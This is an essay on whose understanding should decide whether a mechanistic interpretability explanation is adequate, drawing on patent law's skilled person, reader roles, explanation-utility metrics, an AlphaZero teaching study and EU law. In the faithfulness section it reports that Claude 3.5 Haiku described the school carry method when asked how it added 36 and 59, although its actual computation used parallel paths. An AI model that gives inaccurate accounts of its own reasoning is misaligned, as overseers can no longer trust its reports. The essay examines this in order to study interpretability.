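# Whose Understanding Should Count When an Interpretability Explanation Is Judged Adequate

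## Patents, interpretability explanations and the question of the reader

Mechanistic interpretability research explains what an AI model does by examining its internal parts and how they interact. An explanation usually consists of a diagram, some text and a set of experiments. Whether it is good enough depends on whether it is true of the model, and perhaps also on who has to understand it. Patent law has long dealt with a similar question. An inventor who wants a patent must describe the invention in writing. The law judges the description by whether the "skilled person", an imagined practitioner with ordinary skill in the field, could make and use the invention from it.

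One example shows how the question arises for AI. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic asked its model Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, and the model replied that it could find no record of him. When they asked about Michael Jordan, it answered basketball. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the difference to a circuit, a set of connected parts inside the model. Parts that push the model towards a "can't answer" reply are active by default whenever a user addresses the assistant. A familiar name activates other parts that suppress them, so the model answers.

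Suppose three people read this explanation. An engineer at the company wants the model to invent fewer facts, and needs to know which parts to adjust and what else those adjustments will change. An outside auditor wants to check the finding on names the company did not choose. A regulator with no training in machine learning wants to know whether the explanation supports the statement that the model declines to answer when it does not know. The same explanation might help the engineer a lot and the regulator very little.

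### What a mechanistic explanation contains

A language model is a neural network, a long series of simple calculations that turns a text into a prediction of the next word or word fragment. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each part influences the next. As the network processes a text, it computes further numbers called activations. Anyone with a copy of the model can see all these numbers, but they explain little, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One suspected reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts have to share neurons.

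Researchers look for features, which are patterns of activation that stand for a concept, such as a city or an unfamiliar name. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) requires that a feature's activity predict the presence of the concept and help cause the behaviour connected with that concept. A common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of patterns, using only a few at a time. It approximates the activations *h* by *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the patterns and nearly every entry of *z* is zero. People or other models then label each pattern from the texts on which it is most active. Lindsey's team used a related tool, with 30 million features, to build a more readable substitute for part of Claude's computation.

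A circuit is a set of individual parts of a network, called nodes, and the connections between them, called edges. One of the smallest fully described examples comes from OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and forced most of the weights to zero, so that each neuron had few connections. A Python string must close with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it, single or double. The circuit that handles this has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Near the input, a "quote detector" neuron responds to either kind of mark, while a "quote type classifier" is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. In a later layer, an attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies the classifier's value to the place where the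 string must close.

A diagram like this remains a hypothesis until somebody intervenes on the model. The simplest intervention is ablation, which means switching a part off, for instance by freezing it at its average activity. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if ablating it ruins the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when everything else is ablated. The quotation-mark circuit passed both tests, but OpenAI's summary of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), says that these models are far smaller than frontier models and that large parts of even their computation remain uninterpreted. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and it typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the behaviour.

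Researchers can also swap one feature for another. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), Anthropic's account for general readers, describes a model naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers replaced its "Texas" features with "California" features, its answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model was using the state as an intermediate step.

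The interventions on the Batkin circuit gave a more mixed result. When the researchers turned up the "known answer" features, the model named a sport for Batkin, sometimes chess. But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make it refuse the question about Jordan, and the interventions that did work had to be strong compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. They also found that the circuit can misfire without intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he did not write, apparently because his familiar name had weakened the default refusal. This is important to the regulator because the circuit seems to track whether a name is familiar, not whether the model knows the answer.

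### What a patent contains

A patent is an exclusive right, generally lasting twenty years from filing, to stop others from making, using or selling an invention. In exchange for this right, the inventor publishes how to make and use the invention, and anyone may do so once the patent expires. Inventors can keep their methods secret instead, but then they have no remedy against a competitor who works out the same method independently or by taking the product apart.

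A patent's specification describes the invention and how to make and use it, often with drawings and worked examples. The patent claims are numbered sentences that define what the owner may stop others from doing. In a patent on a light bulb with a new kind of filament, the specification would explain how to make and mount the filament, while a patent claim might cover every lamp that contains one. Under the enablement requirement, an inventor whose specification explains only one type of bulb may not claim all bulbs.

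An interpretability explanation has rough counterparts to a patent's claim and specification. The interpretability claim, for example "refusal is the model's default", covers some range of cases, as a patent claim does. The diagrams, feature labels and experiments support it much as a specification supports a patent claim, and they can cover fewer cases than the claim does. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they published are the successes.

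### Faithfulness and intelligibility

An explanation's faithfulness is easily confused with its intelligibility. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation matches what the model computes, regardless of who reads it. Intelligibility is how well a given reader can understand and use the explanation.

A model's account of its own reasoning can be intelligible without being faithful. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59. When Lindsey and colleagues asked how it had done so, it described the method children learn at school: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. Any reader can follow that explanation, but it does not describe what happened inside the model. The researchers found two paths running in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked out only that the sum of a number ending in 6 and one ending in 9 must end in 5. Together the two paths produced 95. The researchers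 found the same features behind the answer when they repeated the analysis on the longer conversation, in which the model went on to describe the school method.

At the opposite extreme, a printout of every weight in the model and every multiplication it performed to reach 95 would be perfectly faithful, but no human reader could learn from it how the model adds. Most useful explanations lie somewhere in between because they leave things out. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that, even for simple prompts, only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" would describe the mechanism faithfully, so the diagrams they print are simplified versions of descriptions that were already simplified.

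The two properties can also conflict. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, warns that stronger pressure towards sparsity in feature-finding can make features look cleaner while discarding information needed for a faithful account. Researchers have some incentive to accept that trade-off. Barez and colleagues describe a "faithfulness–understandability gap", in which papers often show that people find an output informative, with less attention to whether it is true of the model. As a result, persuasive explanations are judged more favourably than they should be.

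### Does adequacy depend on a reader?

On one view, an explanation's adequacy depends only on how it relates to the model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) offers support for this view by requiring independence, meaning that something the explanation cannot shape must be able to refute it. The paper cites earlier experiments in which some explanation methods gave the same output even after the experimenters had randomised the model's weights. Such output may look convincing, but it cannot be about the model. The remedy is a counterfactual test. An explanation implies what would happen if a certain part of the model were altered, so researchers alter that part and observe what happens, and the result does not depend on whether anyone feels they have understood.

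The opposing view is that adequacy also depends on a reader. Some definitions of the field already lean this way. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability as translating a network's computations into "human-understandable algorithms", which presupposes a human reader. Anthropic's researchers write that "interpretability is ultimately a human project". *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) gives a more formal version, splitting the complexity of an explanation into an objective part, set by its structure, and a subjective part that varies with the interpreter. On that account, even faithfulness is relative, because the interpreter chooses which errors count and on which inputs.

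The printout of weights passes every counterfactual test, so anyone who thinks adequacy doesn't depend on a reader must either accept it as an adequate explanation or add a requirement of simplicity. Simplicity can be partly measured without a reader. Gao and colleagues used the number of edges in a circuit as their main measure of interpretability. But they call size only a proxy, so they also spent roughly a researcher-day on each of three circuits, checking by hand that the model was running an algorithm a person could understand. Counting edges also doesn't establish what the nodes mean, and the label "quote detector" is informative only to someone who knows what quotation marks do in Python.

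The reader-dependent view has a weakness, because if a reader's satisfaction were enough, the model's false claim that it added by carrying the 1 would be an excellent explanation. Faithfulness must therefore remain a separate condition, however clear the explanation is. The disagreement is over whether an explanation must meet any other condition.

The term "the reader" also combines what a person knows with what the person needs to do. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should judge a division of a network into parts by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand, and that no single division is the true one. They compare this to biology, where researchers study organs, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one. An engineer and an auditor with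 the same training could therefore need different explanations of the same circuit because their jobs differ.

### What patent law offers, and where the comparison breaks

Patent law fixes both of these things in advance by giving the skilled person a set level of knowledge and a set task, which is to make and use the invention. The standard does not depend on who actually reads the document, so neither an inventor nor a challenger can settle whether a specification is adequate by producing a single reader who could or could not follow it. The standard also concerns what the reader can do, which is easier to check than whether the reader feels they understand.

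Interpretability has no agreed reader of this kind. Its tools are designed for people with technical expertise, and *PatchLens* (2026) notes that almost all the evidence on how users read interpretability output comes from other sorts of explanation. Patent law offers, by analogy, a worked-out way of specifying a reader, with a long record of disputes over how to apply it. It does not govern explanations of AI models or settle what an auditor should accept.

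The main difference is that a patent explains how to build something, while an interpretability explanation describes something that already exists. A skilled person who follows a patent's specification and builds a working lamp has shown that the specification was good enough. Nobody needs an explanation of Claude to run it, and anyone with the weights could copy the model exactly without understanding any of it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka cite the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who compares interpretability work to reverse-engineering a compiled computer program. People can run such a program without knowing how it works.

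An explanation of an existing object also has to be right about how that object works, while a recipe only has to produce the intended result. An inventor's instructions are adequate if they reliably produce a good filament, even if the inventor misunderstands the chemistry. But an account of the Batkin circuit that gets the mechanism wrong fails as an explanation, even if it is useful for adjusting the model.

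"Make and use" therefore needs a substitute, and prediction is one candidate. Gao and colleagues also studied how a model selects one or two brackets to close a Python list. They found that it computes the depth of nesting by averaging a signal over all the preceding text. They predicted that a longer list would dilute the average and cause the model to treat a nested list as flat. When they tested this, the model failed as predicted, and so did ordinary, densely connected models of similar ability. The explanation let them make a prediction that merely having the model would not have. But the people who made the prediction had also found the circuit. A standard modelled on the skilled person would require that an outsider could make the same prediction from the written account alone.

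## Who reads interpretability explanations and how their understanding is tested

An outsider who tries to predict a model's behaviour from a written explanation could be a researcher at another laboratory, an auditor, or a loan applicant rejected by a bank's model. Anyone who judges an explanation by its effect on readers has to decide which readers to test and what would show that they understood it.

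### The candidate readers

*Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) identifies six roles people can have in relation to a machine learning system. Creators build or own the system. Operators give it inputs and receive its outputs, and executors make decisions using those outputs. Decision-subjects are the people those decisions affect, data-subjects are the people whose personal data was used to train the system, and examiners audit or investigate it. One person can have several roles. For example, a driver using a route-planning app both operates it and decides which route to take.

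Tomsett and colleagues mostly had everyday scenarios in mind, such as online advertising and credit scoring. For mechanistic explanations of large models, a slightly different list is more useful: model developers, interpretability researchers, outside auditors, regulators, experts in the subject the model works on, and people affected by its decisions.

Developers, like the engineer in the Batkin example, want to change the model. According to Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, engineers can work with incomplete explanations because they know models' limitations and can run their own experiments.

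Interpretability researchers often work alongside developers, but they want to know whether an explanation is correct and whether it holds for other inputs or models. A developer may accept a rough explanation if the fix works, whereas a researcher who builds on an incorrect description of a circuit will carry the error into later work.

Outside auditors check a developer's claims about its model. Tomsett and colleagues distinguish safety testers, who look at outputs a system might produce, from auditors and forensic investigators, who look at outputs it has already produced. All of them need to know where an explanation would fail, and what they can learn depends on the access the developer gives them.

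Regulators decide whether to permit, restrict or penalise the use of a model, and may have to establish who is responsible when it causes harm. Gilpin and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that runs into a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car's software interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to know that the car swerved to save a life, and a court wants to know who is responsible for the damage. Regulators also need to compare many cases and trace the human decisions made around the system, so a diagram of the features active on a single prompt gives them very little of what they need.

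Subject experts, such as doctors or chemists, can judge a model's reasoning about their field without knowing how a neural network works. If a system warns that a patient may be developing heart failure, a doctor will want to see the relevant factors ranked by importance, a comparison with other patients, and how the prognosis would change if some factors changed. The network's weights would not help the doctor, although a developer might need them.

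People affected by a decision usually want to know why it went against them and what they can do about it. Their interests can conflict with those of other readers. A loan applicant wants to know how to get a better risk score, but the lender may worry that applicants who understand the model too well will game it, and so has a reason to withhold the explanation that would help the applicant most.

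A person's role is an imperfect guide to what they need. *Beyond Expertise and Roles* (2021) criticises role-based lists for confusing what people know with what they need to find out. Developers tend to know the most about machine learning and need to examine individual cases and features to debug a model. But an auditor might want the same detail without having the same expertise. The lists also tend to treat roles as fixed, although people move between them.

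It is therefore better to describe a reader's knowledge and purpose separately, as patent law does for the skilled person. Sokol and Flach (2020), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, similarly proposed that each explanation method come with a standard document that names its intended audience and uses. The document would also state how much background knowledge the audience needs, and whether this is knowledge of machine learning or of the subject the model works on.

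### The argument that adequacy is relative to an audience

If readers differ this much, perhaps an explanation can only be adequate for a particular reader. Zhou and Danks (2020) give the fullest argument for this position in *Different "Intelligibility" for Different Folks*. They start from the premise that intelligibility is valuable only when it helps people reach their goals, so someone who can do everything they want with a black box has no reason to ask for an explanation. One objection is that some researchers want to understand models for its own sake. Zhou and Danks can reply that this is also a goal, and they classify anyone who has it as an engineer, whatever their job. This reply protects the premise but makes it less informative, because almost any reason for wanting an explanation now counts as a goal.

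They then observe that people have different goals for the same system, and sort them into Engineers, Users and "Affectees". For a face recognition system, the Engineers would be the people who develop it, the Users would be the people who run photographs through it, and the Affectees would be the people it identifies.

The next premise is more controversial. Zhou and Danks argue that different goals require different kinds of information, so varying the detail of a single explanation would not work for everyone. Affectees control at most the system's inputs, so they need to know how the output would have changed with different inputs. This information need not describe the system's internal workings. Someone who knows that a system computes *x*² − *y*² can predict every output without knowing whether it squares the numbers and subtracts, or multiplies *x* + *y* by *x* − *y*. Users need to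 know what the system is for and in which conditions it performs acceptably. Only Engineers need to know the internal causes, because only they intend to alter them.

Mechanistic explanations describe internal causes, so on this view most people have no direct use for them. Zhou and Danks wrote in 2020 that deep networks could almost never be understood at this level with the methods then available. Circuit research has since let engineers understand parts of some models, but that doesn't affect the argument about people who aren't engineers.

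In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019) began with a dictionary definition of an explanation as the details or reasons someone gives to make something clear or easy to understand. They defined explainability relative to a given audience because both the choice of details and whether they make the matter clear depend on the audience. Tomsett and colleagues likewise defined an explanation as the information a system provides, an interpretation as the understanding someone gains from it, and interpretability as the extent to which that person gains and can use the information.

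These premises make a good case that intelligibility depends on the audience, but they do not show that adequacy depends only on the audience. The definition Barredo Arrieta and colleagues propose does not require the details to be true, although their survey also lists an older definition under which an explanation must be both comprehensible to people and an accurate proxy for the system.

The opposing view is that an explanation is only as good as its match to the mechanism. Kim (2018), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test*, describes the two positions using terms from the philosophy of science. On a "non-pragmatic" theory, an explanation is the correct answer to a why-question, while on a "pragmatic" theory it is a good answer to give to a particular audience. Kim imagines a kindergartner who asks a biomedical researcher why his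 brother has Down's syndrome and receives a recent scientific paper about chromosome 21. On the non-pragmatic theory, the paper explains the condition even though the boy can't understand it.

This theory has some appeal for AI because a developer could not make a poor explanation adequate by finding a less demanding reader, and two auditors who disagreed could settle the matter by experimenting on the model. But the theory doesn't help us choose among the many true accounts of a model, and the boy still doesn't know why his brother has the condition. Kim prefers the pragmatic theory for AI because the demand for explanations comes largely from what users can legitimately expect, and an explanation they cannot understand does nothing to meet those expectations.

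### An explanation that satisfies its reader and is false

Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and the bank tells the applicant that her debts were too high for her income. She finds this clear and plausible, and she doesn't complain. In fact the model relied on her postcode, and her debts made no difference.

Readers are probably easy to satisfy. Gilpin and colleagues cite a 1978 finding by Langer that people are satisfied with "placebic" information, which has the form of an explanation but little content. Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022), in *Sensible AI*, report that access to explanation tools often leads people to trust models too much. They also suggest, based on a theory of how people in organisations make sense of events, that someone given several plausible explanations is not inclined to search for the accurate one. This suggestion is theoretical, not an experimental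 result, but it fits the evidence on over-trust.

Under the non-pragmatic theory, the bank's explanation is inadequate because it does not match the model's mechanism. Zhou and Danks can reject it too, because they distinguish between a system seeming intelligible to someone and her understanding it well enough to reach her goals. If the applicant pays off her debts and applies again, the model will reject her again. If the postcode is a proxy for ethnicity, she has also lost the chance to complain of discrimination.

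The two views differ on falsehoods that do the reader no harm. For example, a user of a face recognition system might be slightly wrong about what it does in conditions she will never encounter. Zhou and Danks accept that false statements can sometimes increase intelligibility, and call this "a feature, not a bug", but they still recommend true information as the default. Most of their real-world examples are simplifications that leave out irrelevant details. A strict non-pragmatic theory would have trouble with such simplifications. If it demanded a complete match to the computation, it would reject every circuit diagram that Lindsey and colleagues published, because each one leaves out much of the computation.

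A more serious problem with judging explanations by the reader's goals is that somebody has to decide what those goals are. If the bank may decide that its customers only want reassurance, its false explanation counts as adequate. The pragmatic theory is much more plausible if someone other than the explainer sets the goal in advance.

Kim proposes a test that combines the two theories. An explanation is good to the extent that its audience can answer relevant questions about what would have happened if things had been different. It must also be reasonably accurate about the AI's internal workings, and the audience must not get the answers right by luck. The bank's explanation fails this test because the applicant would wrongly say that she would have got the loan if her debts had been lower.

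"Reasonably accurate" is vague, and Kim allows it to vary with the audience. A picture of humans descending from apes may be accurate enough for a kindergartner, but a biology student would need the correct version, in which humans and apes share an ancestor that was not an ape. So the audience affects how much an explanation may simplify, but an explanation that is wrong about what the model relied on fails Kim's test for every audience. This seems the most defensible position because it requires faithfulness for every reader and lets the reader's purpose determine which faithful details to include.

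### Testing what readers have understood

Asking readers whether they understood the bank's explanation would not have revealed that it was false. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, treats a recipient's understanding as an empirical question that nobody can settle just by making information about the model visible. The survey by Barez and colleagues proposes several ways to measure what readers can do with an explanation.

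The main one is explanation utility, the rise in readers' accuracy at predicting the model when they have the explanation. The predictions concern held-out inputs, meaning cases that played no part in producing or illustrating the explanation:

Explanation utility = P(correct prediction | with explanation) − P(correct prediction | no explanation)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". Subtracting the second term removes the predictions that readers would have got right without the explanation, by guessing or from general knowledge of how such models behave. If each question has three possible answers, a reader who understands nothing will still get about a third of the questions right. A negative result would mean that the explanation had misled its readers.

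An example with invented figures shows how much the result can depend on the reader. Three groups try to predict whether a model will refuse each of 100 held-out requests, first without an explanation and then with one. All three receive the same explanation.

| Readers | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation | Explanation utility | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researchers | 60 | 85 | 0.25 | 25 of 40 |
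| Auditors | 58 | 66 | 0.08 | 8 of 42 |
| Affected people | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 of 50 |

The explanation removes more than half of the researchers' errors, about a fifth of the auditors', and none of the affected people's. The average utility across the three groups is 0.11, which isn't representative of any of them. A company could truthfully report a utility of 0.25 from this experiment, but a regulator couldn't learn from that figure whether auditors could use the explanation.

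The auditors' improvement is also uncertain. If each score came from 100 independent answers, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −5 to 21 percentage points, so the explanation might not have helped them. The researchers' interval would run from about 13 to 37 points. A real experiment would also need several readers in each group, since 100 answers from one auditor are weak evidence about auditors in general. It would need different but equally difficult cases in the two rounds, or a separate group of readers for each round, because people may improve with practice.

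Barez and colleagues recognise that readers' expertise can distort such results. An explanation that makes sense to interpretability researchers may be opaque to experts in the model's subject, or vice versa. Explanation utility is therefore best reported as *U*(*E*, *R*, *D*), where *E* is the explanation, *R* is the group of readers and *D* is the set of cases. The survey's formula leaves *R* unstated.

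To detect a false explanation, a prediction test must also include cases where the false explanation and the true one lead to different predictions. Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of adding 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 leads a reader to expect 95, which is the model's answer. Most readers would expect 95 without any explanation, so the account would have almost no utility on ordinary sums, and neither would a true account of the two parallel paths. The two accounts differ only on unusual cases, such as when researchers switch off the path that works out the last digit. The true account suggests that the model would then give roughly the right total with an unreliable last digit, while the school method gives no reason to expect this.

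Debugging utility measures whether an explanation helps people repair the model:

Debugging utility = P(error fixed | with explanation) − P(error fixed | no explanation)

If engineers fix 18 of 40 known errors with the explanation and 10 of 40 without it, its debugging utility is 0.45 − 0.25 = 0.20. This measure is close to what developers want from an explanation, but it does not count new errors that a repair introduces, so the experimenters would have to check for those separately. It is also of little use for testing readers who cannot change the model. Another of the survey's tests suits auditors better. Readers see a model's errors and try to identify the cause, with and without the explanation, and the experimenters record the readers' accuracy and the time they take.

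A third measure is the extent to which different readers interpret the same explanation in the same way. Barez and colleagues suggest Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic that corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the proportion of cases on which two readers agree, and *p*ₑ is the proportion on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

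Suppose two auditors read descriptions of 100 features and label each feature "relevant to refusals" or "not relevant". One labels 50 relevant, the other labels 60 relevant, and they agree on 80. By chance they would both say "relevant" in 0.5 × 0.6 = 30 per cent of cases and both say "not relevant" in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 per cent, so *p*ₑ is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If each auditor had labelled only 10 features relevant, they would be expected to agree on 82 by chance. Actual agreement on 82 would then give a kappa of 0, so although they agreed on slightly more features than before, this would be no evidence that the descriptions meant the same thing to both auditors.

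A high kappa doesn't show that the readers are right. Two auditors who took the same training course might make the same mistake, and a clear but misleading description can lead readers to the same wrong conclusion. Low agreement is more informative because it suggests that the description is ambiguous or that the readers lack some of the knowledge it assumes.

None of these measures has an obvious passing score. Barez and colleagues note that thresholds for success may lack a theoretical basis, and that studies with human readers are slow and expensive. Kim suggests that regulators could set a minimum score for each area of use, and compares this to the 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, which is also a convention. Anyone setting such a score would also have to specify which readers to test.

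### Chess grandmasters as readers

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts in a subject could learn from the inside of a model without knowing any machine learning. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they taught four chess grandmasters ideas taken from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays better than any human. All four were current or former world champions.

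The researchers represented each concept as a direction in AlphaZero's internal activations. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with worse lines that it had considered and rejected. They then looked for a sparse vector *v*, one with few non-zero entries, that scored the preferred line at least as highly at every step:

minimise ‖*v*‖₁ subject to *v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

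Here *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the network's activations on the preferred and the rejected line, and ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries. The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by avoiding something.

The grandmasters never saw most of the concepts. To test whether a concept was teachable, the researchers trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated it, and compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The researchers then removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder because they did not distinguish AlphaZero's games well enough from human ones.

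The grandmasters never saw the vectors or any names for the concepts. In the first phase, each grandmaster tried to solve four puzzles illustrating each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations. In the third, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases and counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

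| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the teaching and 24 of 51 afterwards, a rise from 25 to 47 per cent. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12.

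One puzzle shows why the readers had to be experts in chess. A grandmaster chose to move a bishop to a natural developing square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, provoking Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the protection around Black's king, which let White sacrifice the queen later for a long-term advantage. Without that weakness, the same sacrifice would lose. A machine learning engineer could calculate the concept's vector without seeing any of this, and a strong player needs no knowledge of vectors to follow the idea. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the teaching and two afterwards.

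The study in effect measured explanation utility, using examples instead of a written explanation. Its evidence is encouraging but weak. Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept because there were only four participants and each studied different concepts. They also acknowledge that the puzzles may have varied in difficulty, and that the teaching may only have encouraged the grandmasters to look for strange moves. The AI students were compared with a group trained on random positions, but the grandmasters had no comparison group. A second group of grandmasters who studied unrelated AlphaZero games would have helped distinguish learning a concept from getting used to AlphaZero's style.

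It is also unclear what the grandmasters understood. The researchers found it hard to say what the puzzles for a given concept had in common, and they warn that their verbal descriptions may not fully capture the concept. Zhou and Danks would accept this as understanding, since they allow understanding to be implicit as long as people can use it to reach their goals. Implicit understanding is probably enough for a player who wants to win games, but an auditor who had to justify a finding to somebody else would need to put it into words.

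### Readers chosen by law

Researchers can choose readers who suit their experiment, but lawmakers and courts sometimes have to specify who the reader is. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, people subject to certain fully automated decisions have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whom that information must be meaningful to.

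A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. An Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet had not sufficiently explained the assessment. When the customer tried to enforce that ruling, another court appointed an expert to say what Dun & Bradstreet should disclose. The expert's list included the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to the customer for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other scores calculated by the same rule, so that the customer could check the information's accuracy.

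The Court of Justice had a different reader in mind, the person affected by the decision. It held that the explanation must enable her to understand which of her personal data the system used and how, so that she can express her point of view and contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of the system does not excuse the company from explaining it. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. Zhou and Danks say affected people need very similar information.

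The Court of Justice of the European Union required the explanation to be faithful as well as intelligible, so it has to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". This mattered because the information the company had given the customer suggested that her credit was good, while the assessment used by the phone operator had apparently found the opposite. The Court held that, if this discrepancy was real, the company had to explain how it had arrived at the actual result.

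The judgment therefore applies both of Kim's conditions, with a lay person as the audience. A customer who receives a short explanation in plain language can use it to contest a decision, but she usually cannot tell whether it describes what the system did. Someone with more knowledge and access would have to check that for her. The Austrian court had thought that only the expert's more technical list would allow anyone to verify the company's account.

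The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, names different readers in different articles. Article 13 requires high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in recruitment and credit scoring, to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Deployers are organisations that use a system professionally, such as banks and employers. Article 86 covers people affected by decisions that deployers base on the output of certain high-risk systems, where those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. Someone who believes that such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

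Under the Act's original timetable, both articles were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 13. For uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, the requirements would then apply from December 2027 at the latest.

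## The skilled person in patent law

The EU's AI Act names real readers, such as a bank that uses a credit-scoring model or a customer the bank turns down. Patent law's skilled person is imaginary, so somebody has to decide what this person knows and can do. US courts have worked on that question since the nineteenth century but have left much of it open.

### From the ordinary mechanic to the 1952 Patent Act

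The first US patent statute, passed in 1790, required inventors to describe an invention well enough to enable "a workman or other person skilled in the art" to make or use it. This person's only role in 1790 was as a reader of the inventor's instructions. *How the Supreme Court Ghosted the PHOSITA* (Holbrook and Janis, 2024) cites the statute's wording to show that the skilled person, or PHOSITA ("person having ordinary skill in the art"), is as old as the US patent system.

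A dispute over doorknobs gave the skilled person another use, as a test of whether an invention deserved a patent. In 1841 three men patented knobs made of potter's clay or porcelain. Each knob had a cavity that was widest at the bottom, and molten metal poured into it held the shank in place. Clay knobs already existed, and so did metal knobs fastened in this way, so only the use of the fastening with clay was new. When the patent's owners sued a rival firm in Ohio, they asked the judge to tell the jury that the patent was valid if joining clay to metal had taken skill, thought and invention, and if the new knob was better and cheaper than the old ones. The judge refused and told the jury that the patent was void if making the knob took no more skill than that of "an ordinary mechanic acquainted with the business".

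The U.S. Supreme Court upheld this test in *Hotchkiss et al. v. Greenwood et al.* (1850). The patent owners' lawyer had argued that clay knobs were replacing metal ones almost everywhere, but under the test even a useful and popular product could be too small a step to deserve a patent.

Judges later used the mechanic for other questions. In a 1910 case about the Wright brothers' aircraft patent, Judge Learned Hand relied on a "skilled mechanic" to decide whether the patent disclosed enough and whether a rival's machine was equivalent to the patented one (Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen, *The Ghost in the Patent System*, 2022).

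Congress wrote the obviousness test into the Patent Act of 1952. Section 103 bars patents on anything that would have been obvious to "a person having ordinary skill in the art". The enablement requirement, in section 112, takes "any person skilled in the art" as its reader. The U.S. Supreme Court concluded in 1966 that Congress had intended to codify the principle of the doorknob case. Pedraza-Fariña and Whalen credit the Act with standardising the concept of the skilled person. Holbrook and Janis think the Act standardised the phrase and left the courts to work out what sort of person it described.

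### Six factors and four people to exclude

Descriptions of the skilled person usually start with the Federal Circuit's decision in *Environmental Designs, Ltd. v. Union Oil Company of California* (1983). Congress had created this appeals court a year earlier to make patent law more uniform. The patent covered a process for cleaning waste gas. An established method removed about 97 per cent of the sulphur, and the patented process removed most of the rest. A company that used a similar process argued that the patent was invalid because the invention had been obvious.

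The court said that judges may consider six factors to determine the level of ordinary skill: the inventor's educational level, the type of problems that arise in the field, earlier solutions to those problems, the speed of innovation, the sophistication of the technology, and the educational level of people who work in the field. Some factors may be missing in a given case, and one may outweigh the others.

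The court also excluded the views of the judge, laymen, people skilled in remote fields, and "geniuses in the art at hand". A genius might find almost any invention obvious, while a layman might find none obvious. A patent would also need to include far more instruction to enable a layman. Holbrook and Janis argue that requiring inventors to provide it would be very costly and would benefit the public little, because background knowledge is available elsewhere.

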